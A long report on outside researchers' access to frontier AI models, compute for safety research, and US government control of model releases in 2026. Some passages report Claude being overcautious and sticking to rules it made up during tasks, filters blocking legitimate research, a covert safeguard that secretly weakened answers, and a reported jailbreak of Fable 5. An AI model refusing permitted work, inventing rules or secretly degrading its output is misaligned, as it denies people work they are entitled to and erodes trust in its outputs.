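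A reported refusal by OpenAI is weaker evidence of a problem if OpenAI often withholds harmless evidence too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious problem, and that OpenAI would withhold the relevant evidence 90% of the time if there were one. If it withholds harmless evidence 30% of the time, a refusal raises the reader's estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. If it withholds harmless evidence 80% of the time, the estimate rises only to 11%. A company can therefore make each redaction less suspicious by redacting routinely.

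Apollo's right also doesn't help with problems Apollo doesn't know about. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to hand over a document only if it knows the document exists. Evaluators usually find out by talking to a wide range of staff and reading internal messages, but OpenAI restricts those conversations and withholds the messages.

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

In early December, before publishing either report, Apollo used its freedom to speak. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That part is reinforcement learning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

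Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks were still going on.

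The two accounts are partly compatible. The largest run can be a rich source of evidence even though it is only one part of one model's training. It could give Apollo considerable evidence about whether training encourages subversion, but very little about whether models have attempted it during internal use, which Apollo also agreed to assess. Chen's word "initial" suggests that more access may follow, but with only four months available, every week of negotiation leaves less time for the work. In a memo, Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

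Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused. Transluce plans to report what access it asked for and what OpenAI approved or declined. A similar list from Apollo would make it much easier to judge who is right.

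## Access for independent and academic safety researchers

Apollo can dispute its access terms with OpenAI because the two have an agreement, but most academic and independent researchers have no agreement with any developer. They can buy access or apply to a research programme, and either way they usually get the models that anyone can buy.

### How researchers get access

In July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which is meant to give 100,000 scientists free use of ChatGPT's advanced features. It was due to start with 10,000 users at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). A separate OpenAI programme for research on the risks and social effects of AI offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which is less than half the median daily cost of an OpenAI researcher's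 coding agents. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, and successful applicants typically wait another four to six weeks for the grant. Someone who applies just after the June review could therefore wait about four months, and in 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that period.

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to use its next frontier models before release. The company wanted new tests of dangerous capabilities and controlled demonstrations of how its reasoning models could cause serious harm without further safeguards. Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

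The closest later programme is the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, mentoring and API credits, but can't use OpenAI's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Unless OpenAI gives fellows access to unreleased models through the API, the fellowship doesn't replace what the 2024 call offered. By late 2026, early access mostly went to evaluators with contracts.

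Anthropic gave selected safety researchers access to Claude from 2022, before it was on sale, according to the company's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Its current Fellows Program provides four months of funding and mentoring, but Anthropic expects fellows to work mainly with public APIs and open models. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Public access is evidently enough for much safety research, but the publication figure leaves out studies that fellows never attempted because they lacked deeper access.

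| Route | Who qualifies | Wait | What it provides | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid access | Nearly anyone who accepts the terms | None | Released models with their safeguards | No evaluator's contract, so no redaction right |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Scientists, at first only at some universities | – | Free use of ChatGPT's advanced features | – |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | People at universities and research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Until the next quarterly review, then 4–6 weeks | Credits for public models | No approval requirement in the FAQ |
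| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Outside researchers, engineers and practitioners | Five months from announcement to start | Stipend, mentoring and credits | A paper, benchmark or dataset expected |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Engineers and researchers, whatever their experience | – | Funding and mentoring | Public output is the goal |
| Anthropic's verification programmes | Organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work | – | Mythos, with fewer safeguards | – |

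A dash marks a detail that is unclear from the public descriptions. Only the last route gives access to a model with reduced safeguards, and it opened slowly to biologists. In June, Anthropic promised to expand access to Mythos 5 "soon". By September, it had set up a biology programme with the US government but had not opened it to scientists. By 9 November, organisations could apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

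### Safeguards as a delay

Anyone could buy access to Fable 5 on 9 June, but when biologists' questions triggered its filters, Opus 4.8 answered instead. On 7 August, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% but kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Biologists whose harmless work the new filters stopped blocking had therefore waited 59 days after the public release to use Fable 5 for it.

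This delay adds to the release lag. If Anthropic's staff had used the model for three months before its launch, the biologist got it about five months after they did. If uplift doubles every four months, the extra two months would increase the biologist's disadvantage from a factor of 1.7 to 2.4.

Anthropic has continued to loosen the filters. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

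Averages can hide how much the filters affect particular fields. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8. Most sessions have nothing to do with viruses, so a virology lab could run into the filters every day without changing that figure much.

### Hidden limits on AI research

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces Anthropic's description of Fable 5's original safeguard against building rival frontier models. The safeguard covered work such as pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and chip design. When it detected such work, it could change the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activations or apply a small set of extra trained weights. The user would get a weaker answer without being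 told. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The company wanted to avoid speeding up developers that might build equally dangerous models with weaker protections. The LessWrong post suggests that the company might have hidden the safeguard to make it harder to bypass. Attackers who see a block know that their prompt failed and can keep changing it until one gets through, while a slightly worse answer gives them much less information.

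Because Fable 5's safeguard works secretly, honest researchers can't notice when it weakens their code by mistake. Suppose a student asks the model to write training code for two methods and the safeguard weakens only one of the programs. That method then looks worse, and the student publishes a false result. The post's author asked friends in safety research whether their work would set off the safeguard. Almost none could tell, so they were reluctant to use the model.

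Critics also objected to Anthropic keeping the full model for itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Users who asked for help with frontier model training would now get Opus 4.8 and a notice (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). Anthropic warned that the visible safeguard might block more legitimate work while the company improved the filters.

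Some researchers soon reported such blocks. One commenter on the LessWrong post was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint. The answers were so good that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without being notified. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a strategy researcher at the think tank Forethought reported frequent blocks over about five days, even when only reviewing documents. Another user could not discuss a published Forethought article that described the human brain as "undertrained". A third wrote that cyber safeguards, including those on Opus 4.8, had been a "huge issue" for research on controlling misaligned models.

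Fewer reports describe trouble-free use. *Model access for third-parties* says its author had not seen outside safety researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, wrote that Fable 5 beat almost every other public model he had used by a considerable margin, but he did not focus on the restrictions. All of these reports are anecdotal. People who run into a block have more reason to post than people who don't, so the complaints show that ordinary research was sometimes blocked, but not how often. Users also often couldn't tell which filter had stopped them.

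In November, some users accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their AI projects. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied this and said the company had degraded answers about AI research only in the first two days after Fable 5's launch, according to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*. He attributed the new complaints to Claude being overcautious and sticking too rigidly to rules it has made up during a long task.

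Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, considers the accusations unproven because the accusers posted screenshots and descriptions rather than full records or repeatable experiments. He does point to a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scored below the open-weight model GLM-5.3. But Anthropic had openly limited Fable 5.2's abilities in this area, so the low score is not evidence of hidden sabotage.

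Anthropic built these limits into the model during training. According to the launch post, which Breunig quotes, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 perform at about the level of the weaker Opus 5.5 in areas such as improving the design of language models. Anthropic says the limits don't affect interpretability research or ordinary machine learning.

Anthropic's launch post names verification programmes for security and the life sciences, but none for AI research. In mid-2026, a commenter on *Model access for third-parties* had not heard of one either. Such a programme could have switched off a filter in Fable 5 for approved researchers. That would not be enough for Fable 5.2, because even Mythos 5.2 has the limits that come from training, so researchers would need a different version of the model. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version for its tests before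 the release, and that this version was better at AI research than the model Anthropic sold.

### Protection for good-faith research

To find out whether a model will help with a dangerous request, a researcher has to send it one. The developer's monitoring may not distinguish this test from real misuse. OpenAI says it supports responsible safety research, but its usage policy applies to researchers too. People who think it suspended them by mistake can appeal through its help centre. OpenAI therefore judges appeals from people who may be looking for faults in its product, and a researcher may miss a deadline while waiting for a decision.

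The terms of service can also leave researchers unsure what they may do. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using Claude to develop competing products, including by training AI models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the company could use this clause against any AI research. A narrower reading would cover only commercial rivals, but a university without a large legal department may not want to rely on that reading.

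Under a safe harbour, the developer would promise in advance not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they followed agreed rules, such as reporting dangerous findings privately before publishing. OpenAI's appeal process helps only after a researcher has lost access. US government policy offers little of this protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law, but companies can still sue or close accounts. A study of bias or deception also might not count as security research.

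### When a model disappears

Researchers can also lose access to a model when the developer retires it. TecAdmin lists 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14 months after its launch. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December. A safety fellow who started a project on GPT-5 in September would lose access to it before the fellowship ended.

From 1 December, Google was due to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead. Suppose a researcher finds in October that Gemini 2.5 Pro refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests (the numbers here are invented). A reviewer runs the same code in December, gets answers from the newer model and counts 15 refusals. The reviewer can't tell whether the original result was wrong. An error message would at least have shown that the old model was gone.

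Retiring a model also prevents researchers from applying better methods to old questions about it. When Apollo tested Sonnet 4.5, it worried that the model seemed honest only because it recognised the tests. Someone who develops a more realistic test in 2027 won't be able to try it on Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's API. Researchers can save the model's answers so that others can check their analysis, but these can't show how the model would have responded to a new question.

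Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of retired models keeps later tests possible, but doesn't give outsiders a right to run them. Its decision to keep Claude Opus 3 available does more for researchers, though it covers only one model. According to *Model access for third-parties*, developers have generally been reluctant to give outsiders access to retired models or versions with fewer safeguards. A developer could help by running a retired model for a few days each year and accepting experiments from researchers in advance. Researchers who need to be certain of continued access can keep their own copy of an open-weight model.

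### How far to open access

Developers are cautious with evaluators because of the risks of misuse and leaked trade secrets, and these risks apply to independent researchers too. Small research groups may also be easier to hack than the developer. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* pointed out that publicly known special access would make an organisation a target for thieves who want its API keys, and might lead other groups to demand the same access. Others replied that keeping such access secret makes it harder to notice when evaluators lack what they need.

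Developers can reduce these risks without excluding all outside researchers. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that identity checks will solve much of the safeguard problem. For the most sensitive work, researchers could use company computers in a secure room, so the model's security would not depend on a university's network. Anthropic already gives METR's embedded staff laptops and desks. Working on site would be inconvenient for academics who live far away, and the developer could watch their research as it happened.

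One commenter thinks a developer could give deep access to a small number of outsiders, for instance a fifth as many as the employees who have it, without adding much risk. The commenter also expects developers to increasingly protect their systems against their own staff, which would make outside access easier to provide.

The commenter's main argument for wider access is that most good safety work will probably happen outside the leading company when it matters most. Suppose three companies each employ 100 equally good safety researchers, and another 100 work independently. Whichever company leads, 300 of the 400 researchers are outside it. A safety researcher who joins one of the three today can't be sure that it will be the one that leads.

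But some of these 300 researchers would be shorter of access than others. Those at the other two companies would have their employers' models, which might be only slightly behind. Researchers at the leading company might also do the most urgent work, since they can study the most dangerous model directly and change how the company trains it. The argument is therefore strongest for the 100 independent researchers, and for research whose results other companies can use.

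## Computing power for safety research

A researcher with full access to a frontier model still needs chips to run experiments on it. At a developer, those chips come from the same supply used to train the next model and serve customers, so safety researchers compete for them with colleagues whose work brings in money.

### How a developer divides its chips

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a standard way for developers to report how they use their compute. In its example, which uses invented percentages, 64% goes to research that makes models more capable, 21% to serving customers, and 4% to classifiers that check for misuse. Another 4% goes to research with little effect on capabilities, a category that includes most safety research, and 7% is idle. If customer demand grew by a fifth, serving it would take about as much extra compute as that entire category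 uses.

OpenAI's leaders reassessed compute budgets every quarter in 2023 and 2024, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Between budget meetings, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the company's main long-term safety team when its requests were rejected. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among the decision-makers.

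When a launch and safety research compete for chips, the launch tends to win. It has a set date and needs chips for final training and testing, then to serve customers, while few people outside the company would notice if a safety experiment started six weeks late. A team whose flex request fails just after a budget meeting may have to wait almost three months for the next meeting. But leaders can also put safety first, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, when it gave safety and alignment jobs priority in the move to secured clusters.

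### The Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The company hoped to solve the core technical problems in that time. Leike tweeted that 20% of compute "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

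OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that its compute budget had never come close to 20% and that leaders had routinely refused its flex requests. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

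These sources were anonymous, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. He resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure, and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, who then returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. After Sutskever stopped working at the company, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining staff, about 25 people.

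OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike and said they would put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. That strategy was defensible, but it didn't explain what had happened to the promised compute.

Later that summer, five US senators asked OpenAI, in a letter posted on the website of the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was devoting to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He did not say how much computing power OpenAI had used for this so far. The next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman described the commitment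 as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company".

Altman was right that OpenAI had not promised all the compute to one team. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many teams to contribute. But it reserved the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. By 2024, OpenAI was describing the compute's purpose as safety in general, which made the promise much easier to keep.

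Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The investigation found that the Superalignment team had received only 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

### What 20% could have meant

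One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year.

Suppose OpenAI's total compute was 100 units in the first year, all of it counted as "secured to date", and grew 2.5-fold each year. A fixed yearly allowance would give safety research 20 units every year. A single stock would give it 20 units altogether, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years.

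| Year | OpenAI's total compute | Safety's share with a yearly allowance of 20 units | Safety's share with one stock of 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 250 | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 625 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1,562.5 | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The words "secured to date" tie the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so the text does not support a permanent fifth of a growing total. "Over the next four years" most naturally describes the period in which OpenAI would use up a single fixed stock. But it could also mean that OpenAI would reserve a fifth of its existing chips for four years, which would amount to a yearly allowance.

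Early readers could easily have expected more compute. The South China Morning Post omitted the words "to date" and described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". A fifth of all the compute in the table would be about 507 units, over 25 times the single stock.

Real growth has probably been faster than in the illustration. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year. If its compute also tripled each year, the yearly allowance would equal 0.7% of the total in the fourth year, and the single stock would equal 0.2%.

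The Superalignment team existed only during the first year, when an even split of the smaller amount would have given it 5%. If The New Yorker's figure of 1–2% is right, the team got less than that too. OpenAI could still argue that it had planned to supply most of the compute later, since the four years end in July 2027, but that would be an odd plan for a team that was supposed to solve the problem by then. It would also take little of OpenAI's compute, because even 17 of the 20 units would be only 1.1% of the fourth year's total.

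### What companies disclose

Anthropic published its own estimate in September 2026. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and the share was 12% for research carried out by AI. The sample covered a single week, 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind have apparently published nothing comparable.

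Reporters described these figures differently. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6–12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". That term is narrower than safety work, and "computing resources" suggests a share of all the company's compute. EconoTimes took the 12% to be the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research.

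A company can report very different shares of compute for safety without changing how it uses its compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, research with little effect on capabilities uses 4% of all compute, or 6% of the compute used for research. If the company also counts its misuse classifiers as safety, it can report 8% of all compute.

It is also hard to decide which research counts as safety research. In 2023, OpenAI listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, among its techniques for aligning AI, but it also makes chatbots more useful and easier to sell. Research on using AI to check the work of other AI could help people supervise advanced models, and could also help a company train more capable ones.

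When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so its 6% is conservative in that respect. Dean and Larsen are stricter and count any compute with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute, though they admit there are many edge cases. Altman's phrase, "safety efforts across the entire company", could cover far more. If it includes monitoring, a company that monitors as extensively as OpenAI could report a large share of its compute as safety compute without running any alignment experiments.

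Safety staff are also hard to count. Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported that the research firm Glass.ai had identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%. Glass.ai searched public sources such as LinkedIn because the companies declined to provide figures. Anthropic said the firm's estimate of 119 safety staff at Anthropic was much too low because safety was part of all its key teams' work, but it gave no figure.

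Outsiders could eventually check compute more reliably than headcounts. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its embedded evaluators would monitor figures like these.

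Dean and Larsen explain how an audit could work. The company would log every job with its owner, the type of chip and the time it ran, then convert the different chips into a common unit. People and AI systems would classify each job. Every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

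The paper expresses doubt that this basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, but suggests that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capabilities research, which is the paper's goal. But if the 6% refers to total compute, the error would be larger than the safety research budget in the paper's example.

### When compute can replace researchers

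In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it with "vast amounts of compute". At the time, a safety team was limited mainly by how many good people it could hire and how many experiments they could run. If AI can do more of the work, a team can also add researchers by running AI systems on more chips.

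AI agents already do some of this work. Soni reported that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that the trend towards automated research, "given enough compute", points to AI that could develop its own successor. Safety research would need to keep up with these advances.

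A simple model shows why allocation would matter more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for progress in AI software:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour in this equation can come from people or AI. Suppose, as an illustration, that the equation also holds for safety research, and that a safety team has as many people as a capabilities team but a tenth of its compute. The safety team would make 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, as much progress. If AI did all the research, a tenth of the compute would also provide only a tenth of the labour, so the safety team would make 0.1^0.55 × 0.1^0.45, or 10%, as much progress.

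The equation describes work that improves AI models, whereas some safety research, such as mathematical theory, needs few experiments. AI agents are also still imperfect substitutes for human researchers, as Greenblatt and his colleagues found when they used agents to analyse the Hugging Face break-in. A safety team with many agents and few people to check them could produce a lot of unreliable work. The illustration therefore probably overstates today's disadvantage, but it will become more realistic as agents improve.

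### Compute for outside researchers

Researchers outside the AI companies mostly depend on credits, grants and shared computers. Credits from OpenAI's Researcher Access Program cover only queries to the company's own models. A team that wants to train an open-weight model or examine its internals needs computing time on AI chips.

OpenAI offered larger sums in December 2023, when it launched Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme. Awards ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, and OpenAI promised decisions within four weeks of the February deadline. Outside researchers could apply for this funding in the same months that OpenAI's own team was struggling for compute.

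Governments have also funded compute for safety research. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million and a pool of up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. It announced its first awards in February 2026, by which time the fund had grown to £27 million.

Safety researchers have to compete with scientists in many other fields for access to public research clouds. The US National Science Foundation opened its pilot for a National AI Research Resource in January 2024 and announced the first 35 projects that May. In Britain, researchers can apply for time on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips.

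Philanthropic funding can be more specifically aimed at safety research. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has run a free computing cluster for safety researchers. In February 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. The grants could pay for compute as well as salaries.

All of this is small compared with a developer's own budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You. If half of that went to research, and 6% of the research half went to safety, Anthropic was spending about $1.2 billion a year on compute for safety work, more than 30 times the Alignment Project's entire fund. If research received only a quarter of the total, the safety spending would still be more than 15 times the fund.

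### Whether to fix a minimum share

The AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about advanced AI, has proposed that developers devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and to transparent safety research. The proposal would also limit which models developers could use for research and cap risk each month, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026).

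A minimum share would grow with the company, unlike the fixed amount in OpenAI's pledge. In the illustration above, 5% of each year's total would have given safety about 127 units over four years, compared with 80 from the yearly allowance and 20 from the single stock. A published minimum would also give a safety team a commitment to cite when a launch is short of chips, so its budget would no longer depend on having someone like Sutskever to argue for it. If the rule covered every developer, none would fall behind rivals by obeying it.

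The main objection is that a percentage measures how much compute a company uses, not how good the research is. A company could meet its minimum by relabelling capabilities work or running large but uninformative experiments. It could also treat the minimum as a maximum. Small safety teams may not have enough sound ideas to use a large allocation, although AI agents could help. The right share probably changes over time, since a dangerous new model may need far more study than a minor update.

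Gan's preprint models a developer that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait for better models. Which choice does less harm depends on how much customers would gain from reaching the end of the period of rapid progress. Dean and Larsen favour a large cut in capabilities research, from 66% to 20% of compute in their example, and would give customers more compute.

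In Gan's main case, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. Gan assumed the starting risks, so these figures are weak evidence of the real danger. A more useful finding is that, among the rules Gan tested, also taking compute from capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

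Gan also finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. This exception matters because much alignment research makes models more useful. A minimum share with a loose definition of safety research could therefore speed up capabilities development.

A minimum share of compute for safety research would work best if it were narrowly defined and checked by an outside auditor. It could apply to research compute alone, so that a company couldn't meet it by counting the compute it uses to screen customers' requests. To avoid waste, the safety team could lend unused chips to other teams and take them back when it needed them.

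The rule would also have to specify how often the company must meet the minimum. A developer that had to provide 10% over a year could supply nothing until the autumn and still comply. By then, it might have released the model that its safety researchers wanted to study in the spring. A monthly minimum would prevent this, and the fortnightly disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would be frequent enough to check it.

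## How the United States government took control of release dates in 2026

Until June 2026, American developers largely set their own release dates. That month, the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that were on the market, and OpenAI agreed to launch its next model to only about 20 customers. Each restriction lasted less than three weeks. No court ruled on the government's legal authority for the Anthropic order, and the government has since set up a review process whose rules it keeps secret.

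### From testing agreements to an executive order

By 5 May 2026, five developers had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just joined Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers also gave it versions with reduced safeguards, and the new agreements allowed testing in classified environments. The article does not mention CAISI having any power to delay a release.

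After Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview, officials wanted a larger role. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the White House was considering a formal review of all new models. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to models but not the power to block their release.

President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that the delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The order Trump signed on 2 June gave the government up to 30 days with a model, whereas the May draft, according to Tech Policy Press, had allowed up to 90.

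### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) applies to "covered frontier models", which officials identify using a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. Because the test measures cyber capabilities, a model dangerous only in biology would apparently not be covered.

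The order offers the government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Reuters, in a report carried by TechCentral, described this timing correctly, but the Associated Press, in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), placed the 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model before the public does. If they had it for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol, the public could wait up to 43 days from the start of the government's review.

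The government may share its assessment with developers and researchers, and may work with a developer to choose the trusted partners. The order gives it no power to block a release or require changes to a model, and doesn't specify what happens when the time runs out. On a plain reading, the developer can release the model on day 31 even if the reviewers haven't finished. It could also release the model on day 1, because the review is voluntary and the order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence.

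That protection limits only the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves the powers that other laws give to federal agencies. Developers also cannot enforce the order in court. A company could therefore complete the review, release its model, and still receive an order under a different law.

Even a voluntary review can affect a launch date. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Skadden, suggested that developers consider whether to add up to 30 days to their release schedules.

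### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a different power to restrict access to Anthropic's models. In a letter dated 12 June, he told Dario Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to the Mythos or Fable models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

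The requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably screen its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The reason for the letter is disputed. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Anthropic called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak and said that models already on the market could do the same things. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

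*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a security researcher who had seen the work and considered it defensive research rather than a jailbreak. It also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a reasonable response to a serious threat or an overreaction to a minor flaw.

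Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said the partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the version with more safeguards. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the model. The government had checked the organisations that received Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and depended on the filters that the Amazon researcher had reportedly bypassed.

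Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported.

### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had shown the government GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models before launching them. On 26 June, a few hours before Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would release them first to a small group of partners. About 20 customers got access, and OpenAI did not name them.

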